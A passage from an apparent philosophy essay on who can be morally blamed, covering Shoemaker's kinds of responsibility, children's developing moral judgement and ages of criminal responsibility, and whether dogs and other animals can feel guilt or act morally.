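Perhaps the argument continues because "responsible" means several things. Watson had already distinguished two kinds of responsibility, and Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argues for three. Each depends on a different fact about the person:

- **Attributability:** the act expresses his character, so we can call him greedy, cruel or generous because of it.
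- **Answerability:** the act reflects his judgement about reasons, so we can ask him to justify it and criticise his answer.
- **Accountability:** the act shows how much regard he has for others, so we can hold him to account for breaking a demand, for example by expressing resentment.

The ordinary guest is responsible in all three ways. The family can call him greedy, ask him what he was thinking, and be angry that he ignored what he owed them. Each kind of responsibility requires different abilities, so someone else might be responsible in one way but not another.

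In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. Shoemaker had told two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George ignores Martha's hints and buys her carnations, her least favorite flowers, every anniversary. She is disappointed and gives up hinting. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks that George is only answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs.

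Smith replies that the affairs are much worse. If Martha finally loses her temper about the carnations, her reaction changes, but George is the same man doing the same thing. It would be strange if he became responsible in a new way because she shouted. This seems right, and it shows that we can't identify a kind of responsibility just from how people react.

Shoemaker's better example is the mother of a serial killer, who thinks her son is worthless but can't stop caring about him. It would be pointless to ask her to justify her love, yet it shows something important about her, so it seems attributable to her even if she isn't answerable for it. Smith suspects that the mother does have reasons, which come from the life she shared with her son, since a woman who gave him up at birth would probably not feel the same. Smith also points out that we take back judgements of character when we learn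 that someone isn't answerable for what he did. We may call Joe a disloyal friend for not visiting Bill in hospital, but we will probably withdraw the criticism if we learn that severe obsessive-compulsive disorder kept him away. Smith accepts that examples about love can't settle the dispute.

The psychopath is a stronger reason to keep the distinctions, because the difference is in his abilities, not in other people's reactions. He can act from stable traits and explain his reasons, yet be unable to see why anyone else has a claim on him. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that psychopaths are responsible in the sense of attributability but not accountability. He would confine and treat dangerous ones instead of punishing them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson has since moved in a similar direction. He allows that someone with a serious moral impairment can do wrong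 in a way that matters for blame, even if others can't hold him accountable for it. Smith would presumably say that the psychopath is answerable, because his act reflects his judgement, and that there is no further kind of responsibility.

If Shoemaker is right, the host can call a psychopathic guest callous, ask him why he took the stew, and criticise his answer. But the host would be wrong to wait for the guest to feel sorry. None of the three kinds of responsibility applies to the fridge, because "noisy" and "unreliable" describe how it works, not what it cares about.

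## Judging children

A five-year-old who tips the family's stew into the bin because she is angry about bedtime isn't malfunctioning, since most children her age sometimes act on their anger. Nobody could repair her either, because repair restores a lost ability, and she is still learning to control herself.

The child is less to blame than the guest who took the stew home. She meant to do it, but she may have only partly understood why she shouldn't and been only partly able to stop herself. Psychologists have studied for nearly a century how children come to understand right and wrong.

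### Judging by the mess or by the motive

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children pairs of stories and asked them which character was naughtier. In one pair, a child makes a large ink stain by accident and another makes a tiny stain on purpose. Younger children thought the large stain was worse, while older children thought the deliberate one was. According to Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, Piaget found that most children under about 10 judged the well-meaning character naughtier.

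In 1932 Piaget argued that young children judge acts by their results because they think of morality as obedience to adults. Punishment is the clearest sign they have that an act was wrong, and bad results are the clearest cause of punishment. He thought children start judging by intentions when they have to agree on rules with other children as equals.

In his stories, the larger stain was always the accidental one, so intention and damage changed together. A child who judged the accident to be worse might have noticed the intention but given it less weight. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, avoided this problem by asking about one character at a time. They tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. For example, one boy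 throws a ball towards the box where it belongs, but it breaks his mother's mirror. Another boy throws a ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. The researchers checked that the child had followed the story, then asked whether the boy was naughty and whether he should be punished.

The table gives the children's answers to the first question they heard, with all ages combined.

| Story | Said he was naughty | Said he should be punished |
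|---|---|---|
| Accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt | 77% | 56% |

The children relied more on intention when they judged naughtiness, and more on the result when they judged punishment. Adults do something similar. If two nannies thoughtlessly leave babies in hot cars and only one baby dies, people tend to think both nannies acted equally wrongly but want much harsher punishment for the one whose baby died. To measure how far children separated naughtiness from punishment, the researchers added the differences for the two kinds of story. The total was zero at age four, 26 percentage points at five and 46 at eight.

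The order of the questions also affected the children's answers about punishment. When the researchers asked about punishment first, 52% of the children wanted to punish the boy who had an accident, compared with 30% when they first asked whether he was naughty. The order made little difference to the answers about naughtiness. Cushman and colleagues conclude that children first learn to judge wrongness by intention, and that this then limits their wish to punish. The older habit of judging by results persists into adulthood.

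Children's views of accidents changed most, with condemnation falling by about 40 points between the ages of four and eight. When the failed attempt came first, about 70% of children at every age condemned it. So even four-year-olds can object to a bad intention, but they find it harder to excuse accidental harm because the person meant well.

The study has limits. The researchers compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew up, so the order of development is an inference. Families who visit a science museum are probably richer and better educated than most. The four-year-olds misunderstood more than a quarter of the stories, and some had trouble accepting that anybody would want to break a mirror.

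Later researchers have asked whether such experiments make children look more focused on results than they are. Nobes and colleagues repeated some earlier experiments. When they asked the original question, about whether the act was all right, even adults based their answers mostly on the result. When they reworded the question, children of five or six already based theirs mostly on the intention. *The Development of Intention-Based Morality* considers two more possibilities. Children may give an intention more weight if the story stresses it or mentions it last, and they may condemn an accident because they think the person was careless, which would be reasonable, since we blame adults for carelessness too.

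Piaget therefore seems to have been right that children come to care more about intentions, but he placed the change too late and wrongly thought that one way of judging replaces the other.

### Hitting someone and sitting in the wrong place

Piaget also thought that young children see all rules as commands from adults. The American psychologist Elliot Turiel disagreed and proposed asking children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. In 1981 his colleague Judith Smetana asked preschool children about ten everyday misdeeds. Some hurt another child, while others only broke a custom, such as sitting in the wrong place. The children thought the harmful acts were more serious and more likely to be wrong even without a rule. Cushman and colleagues cite her study as evidence that three-year-olds can separate moral rules from conventions.

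Later work has made the distinction look less clear. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. The adults were much more willing to condone the whipping if it happened centuries ago, when it was an accepted punishment, than if it happened today. So people don't always treat rules against harm as independent of authority and custom. But this doesn't undermine Smetana's simpler finding that small children object to hitting even when no teacher has forbidden it.

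So the girl who threw away the stew could probably tell that leaving people hungry is worse than eating with her fingers. But the children in these experiments are calm and judge characters in stories, while she had to judge her own act when she was furious, and then stop herself. We can learn much more from the experiments about how children recognise a reason than about whether they can act on it.

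### Rehearsing for adult life

Strawson noticed that parents can't consistently take either of his two attitudes towards a young child. If they only managed her, they would ignore how much she can already understand, and if they resented her as they would an adult, they would demand too much of her. He thought they have to compromise, and that what starts as a rehearsal for ordinary adult relations gradually turns into them.

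He also used children to argue that determinism doesn't threaten responsibility. He thought it would be grotesque to suppose that causes gradually stop determining what a girl does as she grows up. If she becomes more responsible, there must be another reason, most obviously that she is gaining abilities.

This describes how parents treat children but doesn't fully explain what entitles them to do so. Schapiro (1999), in *What is a child?*, observes that it is normally wrong to treat someone as if her life isn't quite her own to lead, unless she really is a child. Schapiro looks for the difference in how people govern themselves. An adult has settled principles for deciding which of her desires to act on, while a child can begin to reflect on her desires but has no settled principles with authority over them. Schapiro compares this with the state of nature in political philosophy, where people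 have disputes but no government to settle them. On this view, the girl acted on her anger because she didn't yet have a settled way of overruling it.

Schapiro thinks that children escape this predicament partly through play, in which they try out different selves, and that adults have a duty to help them. But PLATO's *What is a child*, a commentary from an organisation that promotes philosophy in schools, doubts that her definition of an adult matches our ordinary judgements about who is a child. An impulsive man of forty may have fewer settled principles than a thoughtful girl of twelve, but we consider him the adult. Schapiro's theory may still explain why we treat most children differently, but we need further reasons to treat everyone over a certain age as an adult.

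Another worry is that her theory makes childhood sound like a defect. If childhood were only a predicament, a pill that turned a five-year-old into an adult overnight would be very good for the child. Most parents would refuse it, either because childhood is good in itself or because the child would have to grow up first to become an adult worth being.

### Blaming a child a little early

Telling the girl she should have governed herself may help even if she can't yet fully do so. The British philosopher Bernard Williams suggested how, although he was writing about adults. He thought that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with something he already cares about. Someone who cares nothing for other people's feelings may therefore have no reason to be kind. But if he wants people he respects to respect him, their blame can give him a reason, and he may eventually become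 kinder. Williams called this kind of blame *proleptic* because it treats the reason as already there and so helps to create it. The five-year-old probably cares what her father thinks of her, so his blame may give her a reason even if she doesn't care whether her brother gets any dinner.

In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) develops the idea into a theory of responsibility. She starts with a puzzle about an adult who can usually respond to a moral reason but fails to do so on one occasion. If the failure was a chance glitch, it seems unfair to blame him for it. McGeer thinks the puzzle arises because philosophers treat the ability to respond to reasons like the fragility of glass, which depends only on the state of the glass at that moment. She follows the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in treating this ability as a skill, like speaking a language. People have skills to different degrees, improve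 them through practice and feedback, and lose them through disuse. Feedback about moral reasons has to come from other people, because we work out together how we should treat one another.

She describes how this can happen when one person blames another and expects an answer. If the person blamed sees what he overlooked, feels sorry and decides to do better, the blamer forgives him, which makes him more confident that he can. If he is instead indignant and says the blamer is mistaken, at least one of them has something to learn. On this view, telling him "You could have done otherwise" is partly encouragement, because it implies that he is able to do better. To be responsible, he only needs to be open to this sort of influence and to experience it as a moral demand.

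McGeer's theory fits children well, but it may overstate their responsibility. Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, imagines an excited four-year-old on a train who shouts about everything he sees and keeps pushing his father's shoulder. His father tells him crossly to look around, because other people are trying to work or read. The boy looks around and whispers for the next fifteen minutes, until the train approaches a big station and he gets loud again. Because he responded to his father's reproach, it is hard to see why he is less responsible than an adult on McGeer's theory, even though he couldn't yet have noticed for himself that he was disturbing people.

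Brandenburg distinguishes blame from reproach in general. When we blame someone, we imply that he showed ill will or disregard even though he could already respond to the reason he ignored. We can also reproach someone without implying this, by telling him that what he did was objectionable and expecting a response. He is a suitable person to reproach if this makes the reason clearer to him and may lead him to act on it, now or later. Manuel Vargas claims that adults typically only pretend to hold young children responsible. Brandenburg replies with the example of a father on a train who really is annoyed with his son and has no need to pretend that the boy deserves blame.

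Adults sometimes need this help too. She describes a documentary in which Earl, who has severe brain damage, verbally abuses his mother after losing a football video game. The presenter, Louis Theroux, tells him to apologise, but Earl says his mother doesn't care. Theroux looks pointedly at her as she cries. Earl looks too, then apologises and hugs her. Earl may never learn to notice her distress without help, but a reproach helped him notice it that time. A reproach can also help the boy on the train learn to notice without being told.

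Brandenburg's distinction between reproach and blame lets the girl's parents be cross and tell her honestly that what she did was wrong, without suggesting that she is as much to blame as the guest. McGeer could object that skills improve gradually, so there is no exact point at which reproach should become blame. That is probably true, but it doesn't make the four-year-old as blameworthy as his father.

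### Is this only training?

A sceptic may say that all this is just training, since the parents tell the girl off, her behaviour improves, and they could do much the same with a dog. This is largely true of very young children. Brandenburg accepts that parents' first reactions are usually just feelings and instructions, and that explanations come once the child can follow them.

Explanations change what the girl can learn. Bennett describes moral pressure as a way of making someone think about the likely consequences of an act. If the girl learns only that she will lose her bedtime story when she throws away dinner, she has no reason not to do it when nobody can find out. If she learns that other people needed the food, she has a reason not to throw it away even then. She also has a reason not to hide her brother's lunch, even if nobody has ever punished her for that. Brandenburg suggests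 that anger at a dog probably conveys no more than a command or a threat.

The girl can also answer back. If she says that her father threw away her drawing yesterday and nobody told him off, she may have a point, and he owes her a reply. Someone who was only training her would have no reason to consider whether she was right.

It can still be hard to tell whether someone is acting on a reason or only out of fear or a wish for approval. The boy on the train may have whispered because he was afraid of his father, and Brandenburg admits that Earl may only have wanted Theroux to like him. Proleptic blame even relies on the wish for approval at first, so we have to see whether the child later acts on the reason when she has no approval to gain. If parents never explain anything, or punish a child according to the size of the mess, they may only be training her. They may also teach her to judge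 as Piaget's younger children did, since Cushman and colleagues suggest that small children may learn what is wrong partly from what adults punish.

Even if reproach isn't mere training, a child may not deserve it. McGeer answers that we should ask whether people deserve the feedback they need to develop and keep their moral abilities, and that we fail to respect them as persons if we withhold it. This is a good defence of telling a child off and explaining why, but a much weaker defence of making her suffer, because she can deserve help with learning without deserving punishment.

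### Where the law draws the line

Parents can adjust what they demand as they get to know their child, but criminal courts need a rule for children they have never met. Most countries set a minimum age of criminal responsibility, below which a court can't convict a child of any crime. The United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends a minimum age of at least 14.

| Place | Minimum age | Recent change |
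|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 10 | The government proposed reform in 2026 |
| Scotland | 12 | Up from 8 in 2021 |
| Turkey | 12, with a test of capacity up to 15 | New sentencing rules in August 2026 |
| Sweden | 14 | Parliament lowered it from 15 in August 2026 |

The Justice Gap's *Ministers to look at age of criminal responsibility* reports that the British government plans to raise the age in England and Wales, though the headline suggests the government may not have committed to a new age.

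Sweden is moving in the opposite direction. Its government first wanted to lower the age to 13 for a five-year trial, and only for crimes with a minimum sentence of at least four years, according to News Ghana's *Sweden to Lock Up Children of 13 From July*. Ministers argued that they had to act quickly because gangs were recruiting children. Most of the 126 public authorities they consulted, including the police and the prosecution service, criticised or opposed the plan. The UN Committee warned that gangs might recruit even younger children. In August, parliament lowered the age to 14, as Estado de Minas' *Parlamento sueco reduz maioridade penal para 14 anos* (2026) reports. The government based its case on gang crime, not on Swedish teenagers having become more mature, so we can't treat a country's minimum age as a measure of when children become responsible.

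Turkey considers both a child's age and her capacity. Its new law sets separate sentencing rules for children aged 12 to 14 and 15 to 17, according to bianet's *Parliament passes law increasing prison terms for minors* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament passes major juvenile justice reforms* (2026), a child in the younger group isn't criminally liable if she can't understand the legal consequences of what she did or can't control her behaviour, and she receives protective measures instead. If she has enough capacity for both, the court generally halves her sentence, which can't exceed nine years for each offence.

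English law used a similar combination for centuries. It presumed that a child under 14 was *doli incapax*, Latin for "incapable of wrong". The prosecution could overcome this presumption for children above the minimum age by proving that the child knew the act was seriously wrong, not merely naughty. Parliament abolished the presumption for England and Wales in 1998, but Australian courts still use it.

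The prosecution had to meet this test against two boys who were ten when they killed two-year-old James Bulger in 1993. A court convicted them of murder at 11. The Justice Gap notes that the European Court of Human Rights later found that the boys hadn't had a fair trial, because they couldn't participate effectively in it. A child may know that killing is seriously wrong but still be unable to follow a murder trial or help her lawyers.

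### A birthday or a test

With a fixed age of criminal responsibility, everyone knows in advance whom a court can convict, and nobody has to question a frightened nine-year-old about how well she understood what she did. It may also protect children from bias. Adults want harsher punishment when the result is worse, so a jury that has just heard about a terrible death may be too ready to believe the child understood what she was doing. In 2019 the UN Committee complained that systems like *doli incapax*, which were meant to protect children, leave too much to the court's discretion and lead to discrimination in practice.

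A fixed age of criminal responsibility has drawbacks. A child's abilities don't change overnight on her birthday. A single age also has to cover every offence, although a child may understand why hitting is wrong years before she understands why fraud is. Adults who want to use children for crimes also know to recruit those below the age limit.

A test of capacity can take account of the particular child and act. The Turkish test covers both understanding and self-control. But a child can know that the police arrest thieves without seeing what is wrong with stealing. *Doli incapax* was closer to the moral question because it depended on whether the child knew the act was wrong, but that knowledge was harder to prove. In 1995 the House of Lords considered the case of a twelve-year-old who ran away when the police found him and another boy tampering with a motorcycle. Lord Lowry pointed out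 that running away doesn't prove much, because children also run away when they have only been naughty.

A fixed minimum age combined with a test for children above it seems better than either on its own. The combination keeps the youngest children out of court and allows for differences between older ones, though it doesn't remove the risk of unequal treatment. Social services can still help or supervise a child whom a court can't convict.

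The girl's parents don't need a minimum age to decide how cross to be. They know what she usually understands, and if they are too hard on her, they can tell her so the next morning. A judge knows her less well and can do more lasting harm by getting it wrong, so there is good reason for judges not to blame her until she is older.

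## Judging pets and other animals

Unlike a five-year-old, a dog will never grow up to deserve blame for ruining the family's dinner, however well its owners train it. Yet when it eats the dinner, owners call it a bad dog, forgive it, and insist that it knows what it did. If they mean this literally, they are judging the dog by moral standards.

People judge dogs by function too. A sheepdog that is frightened of sheep is a poor sheepdog, though it may be a delightful pet. Household training also aims to make a dog function properly among people, as Benz-Schwarzburg, Monsó and Huber (2020) point out in *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs*. For example, a pet mustn't chew the sofa or chase the neighbour's cat. So we can't tell from the words "bad dog" alone whether an owner is judging the dog by its function or by moral standards.

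### What we owe a dog

Most people think we can wrong a dog but not a hammer. Millin (2020), in *Robot Rights, an Approach Appealing to Animal Rights Theory*, explains the difference by comparing children with stones. We may protect a stone for its historic value, but we do that for the people who care about its history. Millin adopts the philosopher Peter Singer's view that if a creature has interests, we have a reason to consider it for its own sake.

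Benz-Schwarzburg and her co-authors think we owe pet dogs more than freedom from pain. They imagine a dog called Frida, whose owner keeps her indoors all her life so that nothing can hurt or frighten her. She has good food, a comfortable bed and plenty of toys, and she is happy. They still deny that she has a good life, because she never explores or meets other dogs, and so never develops the abilities that dogs have. An owner's duties are especially demanding because people bred dogs to depend on them, and because a dog has very little say in who looks after it. Owners have these duties whether or not the dog has any in return.

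To see how much of the difference between a dog and a hammer comes from what we owe the dog, we can imagine two other animals. The first looks for food, learns from rewards and finds its way round obstacles as a dog does, but feels nothing and has no interests. We would still explain its behaviour by its goals and train it instead of repairing it, but harsh training would not be cruel. The second is an old dog that can feel pain but is too ill to do anything. We would owe it care even though we could not train it to do anything.

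The dog differs morally from the hammer almost entirely because the dog is a moral patient. We correct it differently because it can act. But neither fact is a reason to think the dog did wrong when it ate the stew.

### What "bad dog" does

Owners say "good dog" when a dog sits on command, though nobody thinks sitting is virtuous. They use the phrase to tell the dog that it did what they wanted, and "bad dog" to tell it that it didn't. This works as training if the dog connects the words with what it just did and behaves differently next time.

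A reproach, unlike training, has to be deserved. Suppose a dog puts its paws on the counter to look out of the window, and its owner shouts at it. The dog did nothing wrong, but the shout may teach it quite well to stay off the counter. If she comes home and shouts at the dog for eating the stew three hours earlier, she is blaming the right animal, but the dog may learn only to be afraid when she comes home.

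A dog that has learned to stay off the counter might have learned that the food belongs to someone else, or only that jumping up leads to trouble. Benz-Schwarzburg and her co-authors describe an experiment in which people told dogs not to take some sausages. The dogs lay still for longer when the person watched them than when she read a book, watched television, turned her back or left the room. Fear of a scolding is enough to explain everything the dogs did, but the experiment doesn't prove that dogs have no idea of a rule, because plenty of people also break rules they understand when nobody is watching.

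### The guilty look

Owners who say that a dog knows it did wrong have usually seen it look away, lower its head and tail, and slink off, which they take for guilt. If they are right, the dog is applying a standard to its own behaviour.

In 2009 Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dogs at Barnard College in New York, tested this with 14 dogs. Each owner told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz then either let the dog eat the treat or took it away. The owner came back and either scolded the dog or greeted it in a friendly way. Some owners scolded dogs that hadn't eaten anything, because they believed the dogs had.

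The guilty look followed the scolding and was no more common in dogs that had eaten the treat than in dogs that hadn't. It was strongest in obedient dogs whose owners scolded them anyway. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), who later ran their own experiment, suggest that these dogs found the scolding more frightening because they weren't expecting it. In a home with several dogs, an innocent one could easily look guilty, according to Scientific American.

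A simpler explanation for the posture is that the dog is showing submission or fear. Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion* reports that researchers class these movements this way, and that dogs and wolves use them to calm a conflict. They seem to work on people too, since Scientific American's *Do Dogs Feel Guilty?* reports that owners tend to scold a dog less if it acts guilty.

Many owners say their dog looks guilty before they have found the mess, so scolding can't be the cause. *Did He Greet Me Showing Guilty Behavior?* describes how Hecht and two colleagues tested this in 2012. Owners taught their dogs that the food on a table was for humans, then left them alone with it. Dogs that ate the food greeted their owners no differently from dogs that left it. Owners guessed whether their dog had eaten the food more accurately than chance would predict, but they had already seen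 in an earlier trial whether their dog was inclined to steal. Owners who probably had to rely on the greeting did no better than chance.

Hecht and her colleagues had let the dogs decide whether to eat. In *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced...*, Ostojić and colleagues controlled this in tests of 96 dogs in Croatia, usually with a piece of ham. The experimenter let half the dogs eat the ham and took it away from the others. For half of each group, she put a piece back before the owner returned, so there was no sign of a theft. The owners watched their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to or touching them, then said whether they thought the dog had eaten the ham.

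Owners suspected 26 of the 48 dogs that had eaten the ham and 26 of the 48 that hadn't. Whether ham was in view made no difference overall either. The experiment isn't perfect, because a stranger in the room sometimes tapped the spot beside the ham when a dog hesitated, which the dog may have taken as permission. The researchers also relied on what owners noticed and didn't measure the dogs' postures. They recommend repeating the test with a machine in place of the stranger.

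These experiments show that the guilty look is poor evidence that dogs feel guilt, though they don't show that dogs can't feel it. Benz-Schwarzburg and her co-authors know of no strong evidence from anywhere else. A person can understand an obligation without feeling guilty, as the severely depressed guest does, but the guest can still tell us what he thinks he owes the family. Because a dog can't tell us such things, we have very little reason to think that it judges itself if we stop relying on the look.

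### Fairness, play and comfort

Animals might still follow norms among themselves. In 2003 the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal taught capuchin monkeys to trade tokens for food. Two monkeys in adjacent cages would both trade for a piece of cucumber. But if one got a grape for its token, the other sometimes refused to trade or threw its cucumber at the experimenter. Brosnan and de Waal took this as *inequity aversion*, an objection to getting less than another. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* lists later reports of it in macaques, chimpanzees, tamarins and dogs.

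A monkey that refuses cucumber when another monkey gets a grape may be objecting to unfairness, or it may be disappointed by cucumber after seeing a grape. Researchers can test this by putting the grape in an empty cage. If the monkey refuses the cucumber just as often when nobody gets the grape, its refusal is not a response to unfairness.

Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, combined the original data from 23 such studies, covering 302 animals of 18 species and more than 60,000 observations. The odds that an animal would refuse were about two-thirds higher when it could see better food than its own. Whether another animal received that food made no further difference. They found no inequity aversion in chimpanzees or capuchins, analysed separately, or in the species in which earlier researchers had reported it. People in similar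 experiments mind a neighbour being treated better more than they mind just seeing a better reward.

The result is less conclusive than the title suggests. The estimated effect of unfairness was close to zero, but the margin of error ranged from a third lower odds of refusing to 40% higher. Ritov and colleagues also hadn't planned the analyses of disappointment in advance. They left out dogs because they couldn't combine simple refusals with the usual measure in dog studies, which is how many times a dog obeys before it gives up. Many of the dog studies have reported inequity aversion.

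Even if the dog studies are right, a dog that protests only when it gets the smaller share doesn't necessarily hold a norm of equal shares. An animal that did should also be uneasy when it gets the larger share. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a 2018 review, reports that researchers typically don't see this in animals, with chimpanzees as a possible exception.

Ritov and colleagues also mention the possibility that the animals are disappointed in the experimenter because she could have treated them better, regardless of what their neighbours got. This would be closer to Strawson's resentment than envy of a neighbour's grape is, because resentment concerns how someone treats us. But expecting a grape from someone is still much simpler than thinking she owes you one.

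Fairness in play is another possible norm. Dogs that pretend to fight usually hold back their bites, and Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce see fairness in how animals play. But a dog might instead hold back because it has learned that hard bites end the game. Delon agrees that dogs in a park follow tacit rules, but he doesn't think the rules are moral. If a dog that hadn't been bitten intervened against the biter, that would be stronger evidence of a moral rule, because it would look like indignation on another's behalf.

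The philosopher Kristin Andrews and her colleagues have proposed looking for animal norms without first settling what animals think. They count a group as having a norm if its members maintain a shared pattern of behaviour by social means, such as shunning those who depart from it. Some animals may well have norms in this sense. But the definition also covers human customs such as which fork to use, so an animal could break a norm without doing anything morally wrong.

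De Waal counts consolation among the "building blocks" of morality, together with empathy, cooperation, conflict resolution and fairness. *Dogs distinguish authentic human emotions without being empathic* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers made owners sad or happy while the owners trained their dogs. When the owners were sad, the dogs spent more time in the owners' half of the room but didn't approach or touch them more often. A dog that stays close may be trying to comfort its owner, or it may want company itself because the owner's mood has upset it. Benz-Schwarzburg and her co-authors accept that dogs catch people's emotions, but find the evidence mixed on whether dogs set out to help people.

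### Acting well without being to blame

Korsgaard could accept that animals console each other. She thinks that animals act, some perhaps very cleverly, but that their desires and feelings determine their goals. Since a dog can't ask whether wanting the stew is a good reason to take it, she thinks what it does is neither right nor wrong. She still argues that we have obligations to animals, because how their lives go matters to them whether or not they can reflect on it.

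The philosopher Mark Rowlands thinks this makes reflection too important. In IAI's interview *Animal Morality*, he points out that someone who jumps into a pond to save a drowning child acts out of concern for the child, without stopping to examine her motives, and that it might be wrong for her to stop. He thinks some animals act from the same sort of emotion. One of his examples is a dog in Chile that weaved through highway traffic to drag an injured dog to safety.

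The dog presumably couldn't think "this suffering is bad", but Delon explains that, for Rowlands, its distress can still have moral content. An emotion has moral content if it is about something and a moral claim must be true for the emotion not to be misguided. The dog's distress at the other's injury would be misguided if the injury weren't bad, so the distress *tracks* the claim that the injury is bad. Rowlands calls an animal that acts on such emotions a *moral subject*. A moral agent also has to understand what it is doing, what will probably result and how to evaluate that. According to *Can Animals Be Moral?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an important advantage of this distinction is that Rowlands can credit animals with moral motives without having to hold them responsible. Rowlands thinks the medieval practice of putting animals on trial was just silly.

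He also attacks the idea that reflection gives people control over their motives. If we need to reflect on a desire before we can control it, we would seem to need further reflection to control the first, and so on for ever. He calls the belief that one extra layer solves the problem the "miracle-of-the-meta". This is a good argument against treating reflection as a source of control, but it is weaker against Korsgaard. She can say that a guest, unlike the dog, can ask himself whether hunger justifies taking the stew, and may leave the stew because of his answer.

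The philosopher Tom Sorell is sceptical for another reason. In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, he says that behaviour is moral only if certain kinds of reason produce it, though they needn't be explicit. Rowlands agrees, and says they differ only about whether any animals have such reasons. That is partly a question of evidence, and a single rescue provides little. The dog in Chile may have been moved by the other dog's distress, or may just have wanted its companion to follow.

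Delon's own objection is that a moral subject is hard to distinguish from a moral agent. If praise and blame respond to the quality of someone's will, as Strawson thought, and the dog's rescue showed real concern, the dog seems to deserve some credit. But then an animal that showed malice would deserve blame. Rowlands could insist that only creatures capable of reflection are responsible, but he has just argued that reflection doesn't have the power to make them responsible. Delon concludes that animals are either less moral or more responsible than many defenders of animal morality suppose.

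Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, argues that Rowlands's moral subjects only respond to moral reasons and don't act for them. Ring also argues that Rowlands wrongly denies animals responsibility by demanding a kind of moral autonomy that is an ideal even for humans. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, gives animals more control than Rowlands does. She thinks they can unconsciously select among their motives, but that they deserve neither praise nor blame because they aren't aware of their reasons as reasons.

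Delon considers whether there might be several kinds of responsibility, and Shoemaker's distinctions suggest how that could help Rowlands. The dog's concern could be attributable to it, so that we can truly call it loving or brave. But the dog wouldn't be accountable, because accountability involves a demand and the dog can't understand one. Smith, who thinks there is only one kind of moral responsibility, would reject this. Still, it fits how people talk about animals they know well, since they call a dog loyal without supposing that it owes anyone loyalty.

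Bekoff and Pierce do count animals as moral agents within their own communities, so they think there is a wolf morality and a rat morality as well as a human one. On this view, a wolf might do wrong by the standards of its pack, but it wouldn't follow that a farmer could blame it for killing a sheep. Pets complicate this because they live in human households. Still, many household rules must seem arbitrary to a dog, which is allowed to eat food that falls on the floor but not food on the table.

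Susana Monsó argues that an animal can be a moral subject without knowing that others have minds, as long as it finds their distress unpleasant and tries to relieve it. Many species could meet this standard, but her view, like Rowlands's, gives us no reason to blame them.

Blaming animals could also harm them. Delon cites research in which people gave an animal less moral standing if they saw it as harmful, however intelligent or capable of feeling it was. He worries that people who came to regard wolves or coyotes as immoral might treat them worse. This is a reason to want good evidence before we say that wolves are responsible, though it doesn't show that they aren't.

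### Who answers for the stew

The table compares what four of these views allow us to say about the dog in the kitchen and the dog on the highway.

| View | The dog that ate the stew | The dog that dragged another off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Train it; it did nothing wrong | Be glad of what it did, without moral praise |
| Rowlands | Train it; it isn't responsible | Call its motive morally good, but give it no credit |
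| De Waal | Train it; it lacks full morality | See a component of morality in its concern |
| Bekoff and Pierce | Train it; the kitchen rule is a human one | Praise it as a moral agent among dogs |

They agree about the stew because the case for moral motives in animals depends on emotions about others' welfare, and the dog was just hungry. To show indifference to the family, it would have had to know that they needed the dinner. So even someone who accepts that animals can be responsible would have trouble blaming the dog for eating the stew.

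Somebody may still be to blame. Delon notes that owners can be blameworthy for what happens to their dogs, and we can judge them as we judged the guest who left the fridge open. If the owner knew that the dog climbs on chairs and left the stew on the counter anyway, she could have taken more care and the family can complain. If she shut the stew in a cupboard and the dog opened the door for the first time, she has an excuse. If she had warned a guest about the dog and he left the dish on the floor, the family should complain to him.

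The owner's responsibility also began before that evening. Benz-Schwarzburg and her co-authors hold people largely responsible for how their dogs turn out, and think owners are too quick to treat a misunderstanding as a fault in the dog. An owner who has fed the dog from the counter for years has taught it to look for food there.

In *Probing Networked Agency*, Balogh (2019) argues that a trained guide dog can bear part of the responsibility because it has a nature that no trainer gave it. The dog does have such a nature, and this limits what we can blame trainers for. But the remaining blame doesn't have to fall on the dog. If an owner took every reasonable precaution and the dog still got the stew, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a sound fridge fails.

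An owner can wrong her dog by judging it morally. *Who's Getting a Head Start?*, an article about how people read dogs' emotions, cites suggestions that owners punish bad behaviour when they attribute it to a motive such as spite. *Owners' Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats* warns that the dog may suffer needlessly if it can't understand why she is scolding it. If she mistakes its attempts to calm her for a confession and keeps shouting, it may snap or bite. Her first duty that evening may be to the dog anyway. Before apologising to anyone about dinner, she should probably ring the vet, because many stews contain onions, which are poisonous to dogs.

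## How people draw the line in practice, and how they misplace it

People swear at broken fridges, and an owner who shouts at her dog for eating the stew may agree, once she has calmed down, that dogs can't steal. If we only asked people what can have obligations, we might learn little about how they judge when something has just gone wrong. So psychologists have also studied how people react when a robot cheats them and how they divide the fault for an accident.

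### Minds that feel and minds that plan

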